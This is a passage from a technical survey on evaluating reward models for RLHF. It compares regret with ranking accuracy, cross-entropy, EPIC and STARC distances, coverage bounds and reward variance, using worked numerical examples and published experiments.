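A small example, calculated for this purpose and not taken from a paper, shows how far regret can depart from the usual metrics. A prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reward model, "CD-swap", is exact except that it exchanges the scores of C and D. The other, "AB-swap", exchanges the scores of A and B. At $\beta = 0.5$, multiplying each base probability by $\exp(r/0.5)$ and rescaling gives these policies:

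| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 |
| Optimal for CD-swap | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.909 | 0.062 |
| Optimal for AB-swap | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.200 | 0.740 |

Half the KL divergence from the second row is 0.598 for CD-swap and 0.043 for AB-swap, a fourteen-fold difference. The small-error formula gives similar values, 0.653 and 0.047, even though these errors are not small. The base policy reaches an objective of 1.00 and the optimal policy reaches 1.99. Training on AB-swap gains 96% of that difference, while training on CD-swap gains 40%.

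If a developer tests the models on pairs drawn uniformly from the six possible ones, no pairwise metric distinguishes them, because each model reverses one pair with a true gap of 1 and their other errors also match. The table compares the models at several levels of optimisation pressure. The cross-entropy and Brier scores are expected values, assuming annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

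| Measure | CD-swap | AB-swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Regret, $\beta = 4$ | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Regret, $\beta = 1$ | 0.310 | 0.126 |
| Regret, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.598 | 0.043 |
| True reward, best-of-2 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| True reward, best-of-4 | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| True reward, best-of-16 | 2.02 | 2.81 |

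CD-swap is the better model under weak optimisation but much worse under strong optimisation. The ranking reverses between $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 2.5$ for the KL penalty, and soon after $N = 4$ for best-of-N. When $\beta$ is large, the optimal policy stays near the base policy, which produces A or B 70% of the time, so confusing those two does serious harm. This confusion matters little when $\beta$ is small, because the optimal policy then rarely produces either.

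In best-of-N sampling, a swap lowers the true reward by exactly one unit when it changes the selected response, and otherwise has no effect. CD-swap chooses wrongly whenever the sample contains both C and D. AB-swap chooses wrongly only when the sample contains both A and B but neither C nor D. With four draws, the probability of a wrong choice is 17% for CD-swap and 21% for AB-swap. With sixteen, it is 79% for CD-swap and 0.3% for AB-swap. CD-swap also leads to slight overoptimisation, as its expected true reward peaks at 2.05 with nine draws and then falls towards 2, while its predicted reward continues to rise towards 3.

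The problem gets worse when developers draw the test pairs from the base policy, as they often do. Of the pairs with two different responses, 34% then compare A with B and only 6% compare C with D. CD-swap has an accuracy of 94% and a cross-entropy of 0.53, compared with 66% and 0.66 for AB-swap. A developer using either metric would choose CD-swap, but training with it at $\beta = 0.5$ gives fourteen times the regret of training with AB-swap.

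### Why single labels cannot measure regret

A better loss on the same labels would not repair this, because no loss on single comparison labels has an expected value equal to the regret, even up to a constant that is the same for all reward models. This argument is also an original calculation.

Take a prompt with two responses, and let $q$ be the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$. Two reward models lead to policies that produce $y_1$ with probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$. When one subtracts their regrets, $A(r^*)$ cancels, and the true reward remains only in the term

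$$-(s_1 - s_2)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

because under the Bradley-Terry model this logarithm, the logit of $q$, is the true gap. The difference in regret is thus linear in the logit. The expected loss on one label is linear in $q$, and so is the difference between two models' expected losses. A line in $q$ and a line in the logit cannot agree over a range of $q$ unless both are flat, which requires $s_1 = s_2$.

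The mismatch between regret and label loss is greatest near certainty. Raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the logit from 2.2 to 4.6, and raising $q$ to 0.999 brings the logit to 6.9. The two steps change the difference in regret by nearly the same amount, but the second changes the difference in expected label loss by only a tenth as much.

The argument still holds if the loss uses $\beta$, the base policy and all of the model's scores. It also holds with $n$ labels on the same pair, because the expected value of any function of those labels is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $n$, and the logit is not a polynomial. Many labels per pair can still give a good approximation of the logit if no preference is close to unanimous.

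Cross-entropy comes closest to matching the regret when the base policy produces the two responses equally often and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then produces $y_1$ with probability $q$, and the policy trained on the reward model produces it with the predicted probability $p$. The regret is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, whereas the excess cross-entropy is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Both are smallest when $p = q$, but they penalise errors differently. If the true reward gap is 4, a model that predicts 2 has a regret of 0.130 and an excess cross-entropy of 0.073, while a model that predicts 6 has a regret of 0.011 and an excess cross-entropy of 0.020.

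The obstacle disappears if the goal is a high win rate against the base policy. The value of a response is then the probability that annotators prefer it to a random response from the base policy, so it is linear in the preference probabilities. Draw $y$ and $y'$ from the base policy, and let $z$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. The loss

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,z$$

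then has an expected value equal to the regret plus a constant. It can be very noisy under strong optimisation, because the ratio $\hat\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ can approach $e^{1/\beta}$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Maximizing win rate is also a different goal from maximizing true reward. In the four-response example, A, B, C and D beat a random base response 31%, 51%, 70% and 84% of the time, counting a draw against an identical response as half a win. The gaps between these win rates shrink from 20 to 14 percentage points, although the true rewards are equally spaced. Once a response is clearly better than everything the base policy produces, improving it further barely raises its win rate.

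### Coverage and the error-regret mismatch

Several theorems relate regret to a reward model's average error on the base policy's responses. The link is coverage, a measure of how well the base policy's responses represent another policy's. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

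The coverage $C(\pi)$ is 1 for the base policy and large if $\pi$ often produces responses that the base policy rarely produces. In the four-response example, it is 5.8 for the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the reward model on the base policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the responses of $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C(\pi) = 100$, this bound is 0.5.

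Huang and colleagues prove that any bound on regret based on the reward model's average error must also depend on coverage. They count only true reward, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. For any method of selecting a response, however much computation it uses, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ for which the selected response falls short of a comparison policy with coverage at most $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$.

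For best-of-N, their upper bound on the loss relative to a comparison policy $\pi$ is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C(\pi)\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. The first term falls with $N$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi$. The second rises with $N$, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. A simple construction accounts for its size. Suppose that the reward model is exact except for a poor response which the base policy produces with probability $1/N$. The model can overrate that response by $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ and still have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. The response appears in about 63% of samples of size $N$, and if its inflated score is the highest it wins each time, so the expected loss can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt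 N$. Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

Even with the best choice of $N$, the worst-case loss of best-of-N shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, more slowly than the $\varepsilon$ in the general lower bound. Best-of-N matches the faster rate if $\pi$ produces no response vastly more often than the base policy does. The KL penalty can also miss the optimal guarantee, at every value of $\beta$, a result Huang and colleagues cite from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They reach that guarantee by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half of $C(\pi) - 1$. A response's probability then grows linearly with its predicted reward instead of exponentially, which limits how far one overrated response can shift the policy.

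In their experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy when a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the answers, and raised it by 13.1% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. The chi-squared method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the smaller reward model and 12.4% with the larger one, so it prevented the loss but did not beat best-of-N with the larger model. Across all their tasks, many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

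Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call a low average error combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, a mismatch is possible under some realistic data distributions. If some bad behaviour makes up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, a reward model can give it the highest possible reward and still keep its average error below $\varepsilon$. If there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad behaviours that do not overlap, at least one must fall below that share, however the developer distributes the data. A language model has a huge number of distinct bad responses to any prompt, so broader data alone cannot rule out a mismatch. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises moving away from the base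 policy.

These are worst-case results, and the reward models that training produces may err in less harmful places. In the four-response example, the mean squared error under the base policy is 0.3 for CD-swap and 0.7 for AB-swap, so a bound based on it is looser for AB-swap, which has the lower regret at $\beta = 0.5$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses an adjustable average that ranges from the mean squared error to the square of the largest error, so it can give more weight to rare large mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on how errors are distributed in the high-reward tail.

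Collecting data from a partly optimised policy eases the coverage problem. Zhao and colleagues analyse a procedure with two rounds of labels. The first round uses enough responses from the base policy to bring the reward error below $\beta$ everywhere. The developer then trains an intermediate policy and collects the second round from its responses. Because the remaining errors are below $\beta$, no policy between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ produces any response more than $e^4$, or about 55, times as often as the intermediate policy does. The mean squared error on the intermediate policy's responses then bounds the regret, and the coverage of the base policy affects only the number of labels in the first round. With comparisons instead of numerical ratings, the required number of labels also contains a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the range of the reward, because comparisons provide little information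 about large differences in reward.

### Distances between reward functions

Before RLHF was common in language models, reinforcement learning researchers had looked for ways to score a learned reward by its effect on policies without training a policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) objected that training a policy to test a reward takes a lot of computation and can give misleading results. A good reward can look bad because training failed, and a bad one can look good because its flaws don't matter in the test environment. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A when it is available, but chooses C, the worst option, when it isn't.

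Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions in two steps. It first removes potential shaping, which changes the rewards of individual steps but cancels over a whole episode and leaves the optimal policy the same. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution, and reports the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. When an episode is a single response to a prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward from the rewards of its responses.

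Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the learned reward has regret of at most a constant times $K$ times the EPIC distance. The constant depends on the size of the true reward and on how strongly the task discounts future rewards. $K$ is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy visits a situation more often than the coverage distribution does, so the guarantee again depends on coverage. To test this, they built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. With random behaviour as the coverage distribution, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference-based reward and −5.2 for the true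 reward. With a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distances were 0.397 for Mirage and 0.057 for the preference-based reward, which matches the order of their policies' returns.

The four-response example has the same sensitivity. These are the EPIC distances of both models from the true reward under three coverage distributions, again by original calculation:

| Coverage distribution | CD-swap | AB-swap |
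|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the four responses | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Base policy | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Only the last row agrees with the regret at $\beta = 0.5$, and computing it requires the policy that the metric was supposed to make unnecessary. Very broad coverage causes a different problem, because EPIC then evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

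*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces distances between rewards that bound regret from above and below. A STARC (standardised reward comparison) metric removes every difference between two rewards that cannot affect the ordering of policies, rescales each reward to a standard size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the attainable range of true reward, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC metric only by bounded factors. EPIC gives neither bound for this measure of regret, and it can be positive for two rewards that rank every policy identically.

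Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric, or 0.873 for STARC with a different norm. In a simulated robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance between rewards by sampling. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but their magnitudes were wrong. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward had an estimated distance of 1.71.

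The worst-case guarantee is broader than RLHF needs, because it applies to any pair of policies that the learned reward might rank wrongly, whereas a developer optimises from one base policy at a known $\beta$. With an unweighted norm, STARC gives CD-swap and AB-swap the same distance from the true reward. EPIC and STARC distances also do not depend on the reward's scale, which is right for policies that only maximise reward but wrong under a KL penalty. A reward model that doubles all four true rewards has a distance of zero and perfect ranking accuracy, yet at $\beta = 0.5$ its regret is 0.089, twice that of AB-swap.

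### Ranking policies without the true reward

EPIC and STARC both require the true reward, which developers rarely have outside benchmarks. As Casper and colleagues note, developers usually train a policy and judge its outputs instead, so flaws in human approval affect the evaluation as well as the training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only human preferences between trajectories, the sequences of steps that a policy takes. It is a rank correlation between those preferences and the reward's ordering of the same pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the ranking accuracy minus one, so it misses the same errors that ranking accuracy does. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which took its preferences from a vision-language model, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict preferences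 between trained agents comfortably better than chance.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose comparing whole policies instead. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. They train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and use the preferred ones to estimate how good each action is for an expert. They then improve the policy repeatedly, every time multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of its estimated advantage, much as the KL-penalised solution does with reward. In theory, each new policy has a higher true value than the one before. The candidate reward model scores trajectories sampled from every policy, and PPAC is the average rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the policies and the known ordering.

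This tests a reward model on the outputs of progressively better policies, which pairwise accuracy on a fixed set does not do. Wang and colleagues report that PPAC judged reward models better than existing metrics in grid worlds and a continuous control task. The guarantee assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. In language-model data, the chosen response is often only the less bad of two, so the last policy in the series may be much worse than optimisation could produce. The policies in the series also move towards the preferred data, whereas a policy trained on the candidate reward moves towards whatever outputs that reward scores highest. PPAC cannot detect when a reward model greatly overrates a response that none of the ranked policies produces, as Mirage overrates its hidden spot.

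## Ranking accuracy and why equally accurate models train unequal policies

For best-of-N sampling, ranking accuracy is the right goal. A reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly always picks the best response in the sample, whatever numbers it assigns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that no reward model can do better than this one, for any base policy and any $N$. Researchers disagree about whether a correct order is also enough for training a policy.

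### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it is enough. They call a learned reward order-consistent if, for any two responses with different true rewards,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\,\big(r^*(x_1,y_1) - r^*(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The learned reward $\hat r$ must be a strictly increasing function of the true reward. Such a function can distort the predicted preference probabilities, but it keeps the best response ranked first, so Sun and colleagues expect optimising $\hat r$ to give the same result as optimising the true reward.

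This is correct for best-of-N and for a policy that maximises reward without a penalty. It fails under a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. In the four-response example, dividing every true reward by ten keeps the ranking correct, but the regret at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.79, higher than the 0.60 from swapping the two best responses.

If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labeling the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss. They train an ordinary classifier on these examples and use the log-odds of a win as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response beats its opponents, which gives the right order if all responses to a prompt face similar opponents. The order can be wrong if the data mostly pair strong responses with other strong ones.

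Sun and colleagues also prove that high agreement with noisy labels guarantees a minimum accuracy on the true order, but only under strict conditions. If a model matches 99.75% of the labels, and annotators are right at least 97% of the time on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least $75\% - \kappa$ of pairs correctly. Real annotators are rarely that reliable, so most of the support for the classifier has to come from experiments.

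The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Open reward models stood in for human annotators. The learned reward models were small neural networks or sets of decision trees that took embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) as input. Sun and colleagues judged each learned model by the true reward of the responses it picked as the best of 500.

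The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, including at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, although the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers probably did better overall because they handle limited and noisy data better. A wrong assumption about annotators can't explain the Bradley-Terry models' worse results, because the simulated annotators followed a logistic function of the true reward gap, just as those models assume.

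All of these runs ended in best-of-N sampling, because training thousands of policies would have cost too much. They are good evidence that classifiers can rank responses, but they don't show whether ranking responses correctly is enough to train a good policy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is. It compares a standard Bradley-Terry model with two variants, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. All three performed similarly under best-of-N, but when the policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, its quality quickly fell under both variants.

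### How well accuracy predicts regret

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and regret directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Any one of the ten could then act as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised the same Llama model against each reward model, using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of success is the share of the attainable gain that a policy achieves:

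$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect copy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the true reward with the same settings. A share of 1 means no regret.

Accuracy on the response pairs of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies with quite different regret. The correlations probably overstate how informative accuracy is, since the ten models differed only in label noise, which lowers accuracy directly. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, the correlation was clearly lower than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

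The choice of test data changes the prediction, though not always as one would expect:

| Metric and test responses | Rank correlation, best-of-N | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy, responses from the policy being optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, responses from Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
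| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error, five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Testing preference models on the policy's own responses did not reliably make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. The quality of the responses in each test pair mattered more than which model wrote them. PPO depended more than best-of-N on correct rankings among the best responses.

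Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with success on mathematics prompts, while the correlation was at most 0.34 for accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics accuracy was only 0.15, lower than for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. Rewording the test prompts hardly affected how well accuracy predicted success under best-of-N, but steadily weakened the prediction under PPO.

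For a fixed total number of responses, testing more responses per prompt was generally better than testing more prompts. The advantage shrinks when annotation costs are included, because ranking five responses takes several comparisons. With a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt helped a little for best-of-N and hardly at all for PPO.

Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, predicted almost nothing about the quality of the trained policy. A reward model that can barely distinguish good responses from bad can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

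In a separate set of PPO runs, adding a KL penalty made accuracy more predictive of policy quality. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05. But the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy, perhaps because the penalty reduced the differences between policies, so chance had more effect on their ranking.

Training can also succeed with one reward model and fail with another that is equally accurate. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgement) with similar scores on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained on one of them. When the other was used, the policy's reward rose steadily but its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

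### Regressional Goodhart

Wen and colleagues start their explanation from the simplest form of Goodhart's law, the regressional form. Suppose that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, $\hat r = r^* + z$. Responses with the highest scores then tend to have positive noise, so their true reward is lower than their score. If both parts are normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, a policy with an average score of $c$ has an average true reward of $d\,c$, where

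$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The same two variances determine the ranking accuracy $a$. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between $a$ and $d$ numerically, but a standard result on the signs of correlated normal variables gives it exactly: $d = \cos^2(\pi a)$. A reward model with 60% accuracy would deliver about 10% of the reward it predicts, one with 75% accuracy would deliver half, and one with 90% accuracy would deliver 90%.

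If all errors were of this kind, accuracy would be a complete measure, because two models with equal accuracy would have the same $d$. But the best-of-N results included clear outliers. Hardly any reward model caused true reward to fall as $N$ grew for one choice of true reward, while nearly all of them did for another, at similar levels of accuracy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, independent noise can't explain such a fall, so some of the errors must depend on the responses themselves, and ranking accuracy counts these errors without regard to where they occur.

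### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues identify another gap in ranking accuracy, which remains even when the reward model makes no ranking errors. Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, draw responses from the current policy, score them, and shift probability towards those that score above average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy receives almost no signal. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

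$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

which is half the average squared reward gap between two responses from the policy. Accuracy depends on the signs of these gaps, and reward variance depends on their sizes.

The link with training speed follows from the gradient of the average reward. With $\bar r$ for the policy's average score on the prompt and $\theta$ for its parameters, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

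$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(\hat r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\big]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[\hat r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi\|^2}.$$

A small variance therefore means a small gradient. That alone does not prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well, which rules this out. For rewards between −1 and 1, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

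$$\text{constant}\times\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, with or without a KL penalty. It is weak, because cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold, and the constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length. The bound can't predict how long a real training run will take, but it proves that accuracy cannot compensate for a vanishing variance.

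A second theorem compares two reward models for the same base policy. The first ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, so training can be arbitrarily slow. The second gives one good response a much higher score than the rest and ranks almost everything else wrongly. Training on the second model raises the true reward in a time proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $y$ is the good response. Similar pairs of reward models exist at almost any two levels of accuracy.

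The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. For a real language model, any particular long response has a tiny probability, so $1/\pi_0(y)$ would be an extremely long time. Real policies learn faster because raising the probability of one response also raises that of similar ones.

### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in practice, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the base policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the base policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all rewards on the same scale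 before measuring the variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
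| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a lower variance than any of the five trained models. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

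After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one has a large influence on them. The five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their results can't separate the effects of the two properties. Only the artificial model, which orders responses perfectly but with tiny reward gaps, can do that, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. The experiment confirms that low variance can slow training badly, but it is less clear how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

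A second experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed from policy to policy, and it was not always the most accurate one. High reward variance did not guarantee the highest true reward either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 65.4. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in its own score, but not in true reward.

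### Direction, speed and the current policy

A reward model's accuracy affects the direction of a policy update, and its reward variance affects the size. If the model ranks two responses wrongly, the update tends to shift probability from the better response to the worse one. The gaps between rewards determine how far the probability shifts. Razin and colleagues found that at any given level of true reward, policies trained on accurate reward models had usually moved less from the base policy, so less of their movement was wasted.

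How quickly a policy improves matters because developers often stop training after a few epochs, partly to avoid overoptimisation. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, speed would matter little, because any reward model that ranks responses correctly would eventually lead the policy to the same best response.

Reward variance is the spread of the reward model's scores under the current policy, and a higher value speeds up training even if the spread comes from mistakes. It differs from the variance that determines regret in the small-error formula, which is the variance of the reward model's errors under the optimal policy and should be small.

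Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. If a reward model gives two responses scores of 0 and 1, its reward variance is 0.25 for a policy that produces them equally often and about 0.01 for a policy that produces one of them 99% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that for some pairs of reward models, the first trains one base policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while the second does the reverse. A measure computed only from labels and scores, such as cross-entropy, the Brier score or ranking accuracy, gives each reward model the same value whichever policy will train on it, so it must rank the two models wrongly for at least one of the policies.

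### Attempts to raise the variance

Multiplying all rewards by a constant raises their variance but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change their results.

A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), already rescales rewards for each prompt. It draws a group of responses, subtracts the average of their scores and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. The rescaled rewards then have the same variance for every prompt, but this does not restore a missing signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that after the division, the gradient estimate still has an error of at least a constant divided by the original reward variance, so prompts with little variance produce the noisiest updates.

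Whether the division helps depends on the source of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and variety of responses, because small score differences were often noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that the division helped on mathematics problems, most consistently in the middle of training.

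*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group instead. The method maximizes the variance of the scores while keeping the same average and the same upper and lower limits, and without reversing the order of any two responses. This moves the best responses to the upper limit and the worst to the lower limit, with at most one value in between. For example, four equally likely responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 get new scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The variance more than triples, but the two best responses are now tied.

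Yang and colleagues report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. The ties could become a problem under strong optimisation, when most of the policy's responses are good and further gains depend on telling the best ones apart.

Better ranking has little effect where the scores carry no signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this with a small Qwen policy and two rewards, one of which ranked responses within a group better than the other. It reports that both rewards gave almost no usable signal in most groups, so the better ranking could influence only a minority of updates.

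### Errors that speed up training

Reward variance does not fully describe training speed either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some reward errors make the true reward rise faster. In their simplest setting, each response has its own parameter, which grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

A mediocre response that the policy produces often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it produces rarely. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all others have a reward of −1. At the start, the mediocre response's parameter grows about 90 times as fast as the best response's. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost all the time, and then takes a long time to find the better one.

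A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1 avoids this trap, and the policy moves straight towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. The error also cuts the initial reward variance in this example from 0.29 to 0.004, so a developer who chose the reward with the higher variance would pick the one that trains the policy more slowly.

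Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify ranking accuracy. Their version ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because such a response is unlikely to gain probability. They trained four language models on 13 reward models each. The modified metric usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

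## Errors among the highest-scoring responses

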